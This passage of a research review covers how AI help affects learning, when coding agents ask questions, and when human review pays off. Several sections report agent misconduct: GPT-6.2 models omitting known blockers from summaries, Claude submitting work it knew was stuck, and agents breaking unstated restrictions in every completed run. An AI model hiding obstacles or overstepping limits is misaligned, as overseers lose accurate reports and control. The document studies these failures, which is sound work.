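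The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped some people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did. The group without AI also reported learning more, so people's impressions in this trial were roughly right.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant.

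| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
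| Had the AI repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33% and account for the whole gap.

The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked good questions may simply have been better programmers, and the top score comes from two people. Still, the four people in the last row were the slowest and did worst on the quiz, and their way of working was the closest in the trial to automated refinement, because the model found the faults and they passed on the results.

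People who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but they didn't score notably better on the quiz. Spending more time with the code therefore doesn't explain the high scores on its own.

### An ordinary chatbot and a tutor that gives hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

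Only the practice period differed between classes. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but was told to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

In one problem, the student has to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base would typically just solve it, while GPT Tutor would ask what the student had tried or what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

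The scores below come from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and adjust for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Bastani and colleagues report a 17% fall in exam scores relative to students without AI. This is a fall of 5.4 percentage points, about a third of the gap Anthropic reports for the programmers.

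GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice scores but made no detectable difference on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the tool very effective. The students who used it believed they had done better on the exam, and those who used GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only 51% of the time, but the harm to students' exam results seems to have come mostly from copying its answers rather than from learning wrong methods. Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Where GPT-4's reasoning was often faulty, students' practice scores were lower, but there was no clear sign of extra harm on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic mistakes, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did. A model from 2026 would make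 far fewer mistakes, but students could still copy its answers.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, the hints and the teachers' material, so the trial can't show which one prevented the harm. The trial took place in the 2023–24 school year. Students took each exam at the end of the same session as the practice, so the scores show what they learned from the practice but give little evidence of what they still knew a month later.

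### Why fixing a fault might teach something

Finding and correcting a fault is a form of practice. Suppose a program that uses the Python library Trio fails because the programmer left out `await`, which tells Python to wait for a function. Python gives a warning, and to understand it the programmer has to learn how Trio runs several functions at once. An automated loop could read the warning, add `await` and rerun the program. The program would be just as good, but the programmer might never know that anything had gone wrong.

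The results for the programmers fit this explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user, and more of those errors involved Trio's own concepts. The quiz gap was largest on questions about finding errors. But Shen and Tamkin didn't randomly assign people to fix their own errors, so they can't separate the benefit of fixing errors from the benefit of writing the code.

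In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking for AI help with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their scores with AI overstated how well they later did without it. People who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more skill, although this last result is a correlation.

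AI help may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people in which AI help with tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension raised scores at first. When participants then worked without the AI, they did worse and were more likely to quit. People who quit early don't get far enough to find the fault in their work, so the harm could extend to problems they never used AI for.

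One experiment in the Stanford review tests the theory more directly and doesn't support it. In the experiment, 97 graduate students in data science wrote hints for fixing faulty programs. Some could see AI hints at any time, while others had to submit their own first. Having to submit their own first improved the hints they wrote, but scores on the later test did not differ significantly.

### When an explanation teaches more than struggling

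A lot of struggle doesn't help people learn. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, people without AI got stuck on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Only 60% of them finished both tasks, compared with 90% of those with AI. The researchers added syntax hints before the main trial. A good explanation could similarly help any learner past obstacles that don't matter.

The best evidence for this comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary chatbots. On a test without AI, that group scored 63.0% and the others 56.3%. A week later, the chatbot group was still 5.1 points ahead.

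Results here also varied with how students used the chatbot. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept their gains on the test. Those who had the chatbot draft their essays handed in better essays that day, but the advantage was gone when they wrote alone a week later. As with the programmers, students chose their own approach, so this doesn't prove that it caused the difference. The tests also had only five multiple-choice questions, and AI access led to some rule-breaking on the first one.

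The apparent conflict with the Turkish trial may be explained by which part of the work the AI took over. Students in the American experiment spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and the test asked about what they had read. In the Turkish classes, the AI took over solving problems, which was what the exam tested. On this view, a programmer who needs to learn to find errors shouldn't have a model find them, but could safely let it write the documentation.

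Hints aren't always better than answers, either. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) compared two kinds of GPT-5 feedback on exercises about designing teaching materials. One began with encouragement and hints, and revealed the answer only if the learner kept struggling. The other gave the correct answer and an explanation at once. Walker and colleagues report that the 199 students put more mental effort into the version with hints but scored higher on the later test after the immediate explanations. Perhaps GPT-5's hints were worse than those that drew on the Turkish teachers' notes.

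In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) compared ChatGPT's help, help written by human tutors, and no help in an experiment with 274 people working on algebra and statistics problems. Learning gains were significantly larger with ChatGPT's help than with no help, and not significantly different from the gains with the tutors' help.

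### What the wider evidence supports

Walker and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that could credibly test cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use has consistent effects. Most of the newer studies took place in universities, so the review's conclusions are less reliable for schools.

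Results from large school trials are also mixed. Among 6,997 American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14, adding an AI tutor to a mathematics platform slowed practice and did not improve overall results on a delayed test. In Sierra Leone, a trial with 1,423 pupils compared standard teaching with eight weeks in which half of the mathematics lessons used a Gemini tutor, while teachers set the objectives and led discussions. The tutor lessons raised mathematics scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a substantial gain.

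Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, became more optimistic after reading 75 studies, of which 49 were broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Deming considered whether researchers were hiding bad results, and found that 9 of the 14 studies with a published plan were positive, almost the same share as overall. That is reassuring, but with only 14 studies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 87%. Counting studies also ignores the difference between a tutor with teacher-written hints and an unrestricted chatbot.

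Averages from published reviews may be even less reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in such reviews, all of which had reached favourable conclusions.

### Longer follow-ups and experienced workers

Few studies test people more than a week after the task. The longest gap in the new Stanford evidence is 45 days, in an experiment where 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with ChatGPT or with traditional sources. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test, but they had also spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the other group, so they may have learned less because they studied less. Saving 2.6 hours would still benefit someone who only needed the presentation.

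A study of 3.2 million interactions with a mathematics platform covered a longer period but had no random assignment. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on unsupervised problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot. On supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. At that rate, a student who would otherwise get 80% right would get 75%. One of the study's researchers told FutureEd that the same thing might be happening in writing and science.

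Usage records like these can cover millions of people, but most show only what people do with AI, not what they can do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap, because controlled experiments measure skill but are too small to show what is happening across a workforce.

In Anthropic's trial, programmers without AI scored higher on average than those with it at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the 52 programmers as mostly junior, but 29 of them had been coding for at least seven years. They were all beginners with Trio, though, so the trial shows how experienced people learn something new, not whether they lose what they already know.

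In a smaller experiment in the Stanford review, 22 novice and intermediate programmers worked with either the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot or a human partner, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Their performance dropped more after working with Copilot.

The evidence on how AI affects established skills is thin and mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite one study in which AI helped customer-support agents learn, and another in which endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, showed signs of losing skill after using AI routinely. People's confidence and usual output could both look fine while their skill declined, so an employer who relies on them to catch a model's mistakes could test for this by occasionally giving them faulty work to correct without AI.

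## Coding agents: when users step in and when the agent asks

Even programmers who can still find a coding agent's mistakes can easily miss the chance to correct them, because the agent edits files and runs commands by itself, occasionally for most of an hour. Anthropic's usage records show that as people gain experience, they approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. The records don't show whether this leads to better code. Agents can also ask for help, but in tests from early 2026 they often guessed instead, though the newest models do much better.

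### Three ways into the loop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to "add free delivery for large orders". The agent finds the code that calculates delivery charges, edits it and runs the shop's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, revises the code and runs the tests again. It stops when they all pass. Unless the owner steps in, this loop is automated, and the tests serve as a mechanical check on the code.

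The owner can take part in three ways. The software can wait for the owner's approval before each edit or command. The owner can interrupt, for example after seeing the agent change the wrong file. Or the agent can stop and ask a question, such as how large an order has to be.

Approval gives the owner regular chances to notice a problem, but most of the pauses will be for harmless steps. Interruption adds no pauses when the work is going well, but it only works if the owner is watching. A question needs little attention from the owner, but the agent has to realise that it is missing something, and the tests won't reveal that. If the agent guesses $50 and writes a test for $50, the test will pass even if the owner meant $200.

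### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its API, which connects other companies' software to Claude. Researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only single actions in the API.

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.)

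People understandably tire of approving steps. If a task takes 60 actions and each takes ten seconds to read, approving them all takes ten minutes. A single edit can also look fine when the plan behind it is wrong, so an experienced user may learn more by letting the agent work for a while and then checking the result. Users who no longer reject bad steps at the approval stage have to stop them later, so part of the rise in interruptions may be corrections they would previously have made by rejecting a step.

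Anthropic interprets experienced users' behavior as active monitoring, but The Decoder wrote that they don't intervene much more often. The intervention rate nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still didn't intervene in about 91% of turns.

The trend may have other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may simply have found the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

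In the API data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was. Still, people seem to supervise individual steps less on the most complex tasks.

### When Claude stops itself

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for both kinds of stop:

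| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
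| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users supplied context or corrections in nearly a third of the interruptions. Claude could probably have prevented some of these by asking for the information first.

None of this measures code quality. Users may never interrupt because the agent works well or because they aren't checking its work, and the records don't show faults that nobody notices. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and better models could explain both changes. An experiment would have to randomly assign some users to approve every step and others to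 watch and interrupt, then have someone else check the code.

### Hiding facts from the agent

Usage records also can't show when an agent should have asked. A benchmark can, because its designers know what they left out.

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that strong models could usually solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators then removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each task. One task, for example, requires the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, a model that supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

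Most gaps only become visible once the agent has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions without looking at the database, it found 11% of the gaps in the query tasks, compared with 61% when it could explore. Agents required to ask all their questions at the start would therefore miss many gaps.

Trinh and colleagues count errors in both directions. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, so a low figure means missed questions. Precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap, so a low figure means needless ones. They combine the two as

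2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which stays low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and its combined score is 14.5%.

| Model and type of task | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
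| Gemini 3.1 Pro, queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

"Solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The scores fall so far because an agent needs every missing fact. If it finds each of four missing facts with probability 0.61, it finds all four only 14% of the time, and at least one of three independent attempts finds all four about 36% of the time. Claude's actual score on the queries was close to this, at 39%.

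The models did worse on software than on queries. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with the usual choice without detecting it. The GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong assumptions. By contrast, in 45% of the Claude failures that the researchers' model judge classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

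These scores are already out of date. On Scale Labs' December 2026 leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 solves 80% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 solves 38% on the leaderboard but averaged 24% across the two task types in the paper, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Within the leaderboard, though, the newest models solve about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. The share of tasks solved doesn't penalise needless questions, so an agent that asks too many could still score highly.

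### The price of a question

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see which omissions mattered. They made 285 altered versions and gave the agents a simulated user they could question.

On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of runs, and having the user available raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%. On tasks that required many different tools, both models gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions for the same gain.

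A model judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included any question, and found that the agent had failed to ask a needed question in 21%. An agent can therefore ask both too much and too little, so simply telling it to ask more or less won't fix the problem.

Pu and colleagues tried something close to that. They varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was and counted its questions over 300 runs of the tool tasks.

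| What Claude was told about the user | Questions | Gain in average progress through the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 186 questions to 266 added only 2.3 points, about a fifth as much per question as the busy user's 124 questions added. If each answer took a person two minutes, the extra 80 would take two hours and 40 minutes. The simulated user answered immediately and lost no concentration, so the benchmark can't show whether the gain would be worth a real person's time and attention.

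*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 incomplete software tasks. It reports that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because the irrelevant or unusable information they bring in offsets anything useful.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that, on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's, by which time the agent may have built a good deal on a wrong guess. Pu and colleagues found much higher rates of asking on tasks from the same source, 87% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Claude. The studies may have counted differently, but the software around a model can also change how often it asks.

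Training can improve an agent's judgement about questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. If *p* is the chance that a question hits a gap, asking pays when

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0

which means whenever *p* is above 25%. A further reward for the share of gaps found pushed the model towards asking even more readily. Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all improved, and training on queries also helped with software. With only 30 test tasks of each type, the size of the improvement is uncertain. A developer whose users hate interruptions could raise the penalty. At 0.3, a question would have to be more likely than not to hit a gap.

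### Rules that nobody stated

In HiL-Bench, missing facts kept agents from finishing tasks correctly. An agent that doesn't know a rule may still finish the task but break the rule while doing so.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks in 20,160 runs, using four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage what goes into its prompt. Each task had a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. When the missing item was a restriction, such as a ban on opening protected files, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but they broke the restriction in every completed run.

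It seems harsh to blame the agents for breaking a rule nobody gave them. They broke it every time, about 2,200 times in all, which also suggests that the obvious way to do these tasks was usually the forbidden one. But the agents also rarely asked about permission. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restriction was missing.

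How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. With one harness, NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, while the averages for the other three were between 8.5% and 10.7%. A company that wants its agents to ask more questions might therefore be able to achieve this without changing its model.

It is safer, though, to enforce restrictions directly than to rely on the agent to ask. The shop owner can block the agent from the customer database, or have the software require approval for that one action, as in LangChain's database example. The owner then doesn't have to approve the other 59 steps, and the agent doesn't have to guess which files are private. This only works for restrictions someone has thought of, so it helps to check the log of an agent's early runs for what it opened.

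### Obstacles that the agent leaves out

A user who approves fewer steps relies more on what the agent reports afterwards. Suppose a shop owner asks for a sales summary, and the file for March is missing. The owner can fix the problem if the agent stops to ask for the file, or finishes without it and mentions the gap. If the agent instead estimates the March figures and presents the summary as complete, the owner has no reason to step in.

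OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

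OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays its finding that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles", which means they were aware of the obstacles they left out. In most of the HiL-Bench failures, by contrast, the agent never noticed a gap. An agent can therefore get better at noticing gaps without getting better at reporting them.

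The instructions are quick and easy to add, and they reduced the omissions but didn't eliminate them. The fix is in Codex, so a company that builds its own agent on the same models would need to write and test similar instructions. A simple safeguard is to show the software's own log of failed commands and missing files beside the agent's summary, so that users can see errors the summary leaves out.

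### How much time agents save

The best-known experiment on how AI coding tools affect developers' time is now mostly of historical interest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. From February to June 2025, developers took about 20% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

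The result surprised many people, and the gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how much time they save. But the result came from a small group working in familiar code with tools from early 2025.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small. For example, suppose AI makes five developers twice as fast and does nothing for five others. If the first five refuse to join, the trial will find no benefit.

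*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit before they knew whether they could use AI, so their predictions were somewhat informative. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much.

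Agents have since taken over much larger pieces of work. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code and used models to estimate how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of this estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. These engineers are also not typical users, since their job is to work on a coding agent.

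Supervising code can also take up the time saved on writing it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, but that total doesn't separate reading and correcting from waiting. An engineer who accepts more than a day's worth of code in a day can't have examined it all as slowly as someone who wrote it by hand. On those days, the engineer must be relying on automated tests, other models and the agent's own account of what went wrong for much of the checking.

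## What the cases share, where they differ, and a rule for stepping in

An engineer whose agents produce more code than anyone can read has to choose which parts to check. A review can do harm even when the reviewer has time to spare, because people overrule right answers as well as wrong ones. Experiments have found that, on average, a person and a model together do no better than the better of the two alone.

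### Why adding a person can make the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

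It mattered a lot who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. One of the pooled papers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
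| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes on the birds for the combined accuracy to reach 90%. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating open-ended content, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating content, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

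These experiments used AI systems that are now old, but a later trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, fits the pattern. Clinicians using ordinary resources scored 75% on diagnostic problems, and those working with a customised GPT system scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the system gave an opinion first. The system alone scored 90%, although its lead over the clinicians using it could be due to chance. As models overtake people at more tasks, letting a person make the final decision will probably lower accuracy more often.

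The pooled average is much less informative about cases where the model lacks facts. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone, which leaves out work that neither can do without the other. A model that doesn't know what a job candidate did last year can't do the work alone, and neither can a coding agent that doesn't know the shop's delivery threshold.

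In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 is far too uncertain to prove anything, but it suggests that the losses may come from combining people and AI in the usual way, with the person deciding last.

### Most experiments never told people the right answer

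Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed all 74 papers behind the pooled result. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

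Combinations in those conditions did slightly better than the stronger party alone (0.12), while the rest did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that feedback is associated with better results.

The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. Combinations lost 0.31 with explanations but no feedback and gained 0.30 with both, although the second figure comes from just 24 comparisons. Explanations may help people only after they have seen a few persuasive ones turn out to be wrong.

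All of this evidence is correlational. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or go without, and researchers may have offered feedback mainly on tasks that were easier to learn. The reply is plausible, but it is based on ten papers. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the average loss as a fixed fact about people, since half an hour with an unfamiliar system isn't much like a year of using one at work.

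Feedback isn't always available at work either. The trial procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe for their heart-sound experiment has no step that reveals the right answer, and staff at a busy clinic may not learn it for months. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had useful signals to learn from.

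### The eight cases side by side

The table gives the main figures for each case. "Not measured" means that the main studies didn't report it.

| Case | What the person supplied | Change in quality | Rounds | Human time | Learning by the person | Data for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview answers | Real details of past work | Rating rose 0.64 with help, 0.58 without | 1 with help, 5 without | Not measured | Confidence rose; skill not measured | Not measured |
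| Exam questions | Faults, from a checklist prepared in advance | Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% alone, 94.7% when told its faults | Up to 4 revisions | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Algorithms | The problem and the scoring program | Beat the best known solution in about 20% of over 50 mathematics problems | Many, with no fixed number | Hours to months of preparation | Not measured | Not measured |
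| AI-written prose | Edits by professional writers | Average rank 2.55 for the draft, 1.99 edited by a model, 1.47 edited by a writer | 1 | About 7 minutes a paragraph | Not measured | 8,035 edits, later used to train a model that scores prose |
| Preference labels | Labels for 6–7% of pairs | Label accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on one dataset | Several | Not measured | Not measured | Worked at least as well as full human labelling |
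| Breast screening | One reading of most mammograms, two of the riskiest | 29% more cancers found | 1 | 44% fewer readings | Not measured | Not measured |
| Programming and school mathematics | Their own attempts and questions | Practice scores rose from 28% to 42% with a chatbot, 65% with a tutor | Not measured | Programmers saved about 2 minutes | Lower test scores with unrestricted AI; no change with the tutor | Not measured |
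| Coding agents | Answers to the agent's questions | GPT-5.2's success on altered software tasks rose from 69% to 91% | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Rewarding good questions improved a small model |

Three of these cases used a checklist, a reward model or a simulated user in place of a live person, so some of the biggest improvements in the table are better read as limits on what a person might achieve.

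The new information each round adds seems to matter more than the number of rounds. The interview ratings hardly moved after the first round, because the automated loop received no new information about the candidate. Exam answers kept improving for several rounds when the model received a new list of faults each time. AlphaEvolve can benefit from hundreds of rounds because a program tests every attempt.

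Writing that program takes a person's time, but it can save much more. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to speed up one kind of low-level code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Months spent defining a problem would take far longer to recover, unless other people can reuse the definition.

The cases also differ in who should make the repair. On exam questions, naming the fault was usually enough for the model to fix it. With prose, a model did no better when a professional had marked the faulty phrases than when it found them itself, and the writers' own versions were better than the model's. An editor who can see what is wrong with a paragraph should probably rewrite it themselves, while a tutor reviewing a law answer could save time by just listing the missing issues.

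The cases also differ in how freely the content can be changed. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the writers' edits, excluding deletions, changed the meaning of the original text. A weak story often needs such changes, but in a medical note they could introduce an error.

The columns with the fewest entries would, if filled, help most in deciding whether to involve a person. Only the studies of programming and school mathematics tested what people could do afterwards without AI. No case measured quality, time, learning and data together, so anyone using the rule below will have to collect figures for it.

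### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a company's model drafts replies to customers. A draft is wrong with probability *p*, and sending a wrong one costs the company an amount *L*. A reviewer costs *c* per draft, repairs a wrong draft with probability *h*, and spoils a right one with probability *s*. (The opening section called these last two rates *g* and *b*.)

Without a review, the expected loss is

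pL

With a review, some wrong drafts stay wrong, some right ones become wrong, and the company pays for the reviewer's time, so the expected cost is

p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)sL + c

The review is worth having when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

phL > c + (1 − p)sL

The left side is the expected saving from repairs. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected damage from it. Solving for *p* gives the error probability above which to call a person:

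p > (c + sL) / ((h + s)L)

With *L* = 200, *h* = 0.7, *s* = 0.02 and *c* = 8, the threshold is 12/144, or 8.3%. If the units are dollars, *c* is the pay for ten minutes of work by someone who earns $48 an hour. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from any study. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Call a person when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| The reviewer repairs half as many errors (*h* = 0.35) | 16.2% |
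| The reviewer spoils twice as many right drafts (*s* = 0.04) | 10.8% |
| Each review also has a training value of 5 | 4.9% |
| A wrong draft costs ten times as much (*L* = 2,000) | 3.3% |
| A wrong draft costs a tenth as much (*L* = 20) | 58.3% |

Subtracting the training value lowers the cost of the review from 8 to 3. That value might come from what the reviewer learns or from later training a model on the corrections. A company should subtract it only if it has some evidence for it. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day probably learns nothing, and a model can't be trained on corrections that nobody saves.

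Raising the stakes, *L*, lowers the threshold for *p*, but never below s/(h + s), which is 2.8% here. If *p* is below that level, the reviewer introduces more errors than they remove, so adding another check just because the stakes are high makes things worse.

The cost of a review also varies with the quality of the draft. In the prose study, paragraphs that writers had rated 2 out of 10 received an average of 10.2 edits, compared with 2.4 for those rated 10. A good draft takes little time to review, so a company may want to estimate *c* separately for easy and difficult items.

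### What real reviewers repair and spoil

The example's spoiling rate of 2% may be optimistic for difficult judgements. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, from which we can calculate both rates for real radiologists. If we treat the AI's suggestion as the draft, *h* is the share of cases the radiologists got right when the suggestion was wrong, and *s* is the share they got wrong when it was right.

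| Readers | *h* | *s* | Free review helps when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
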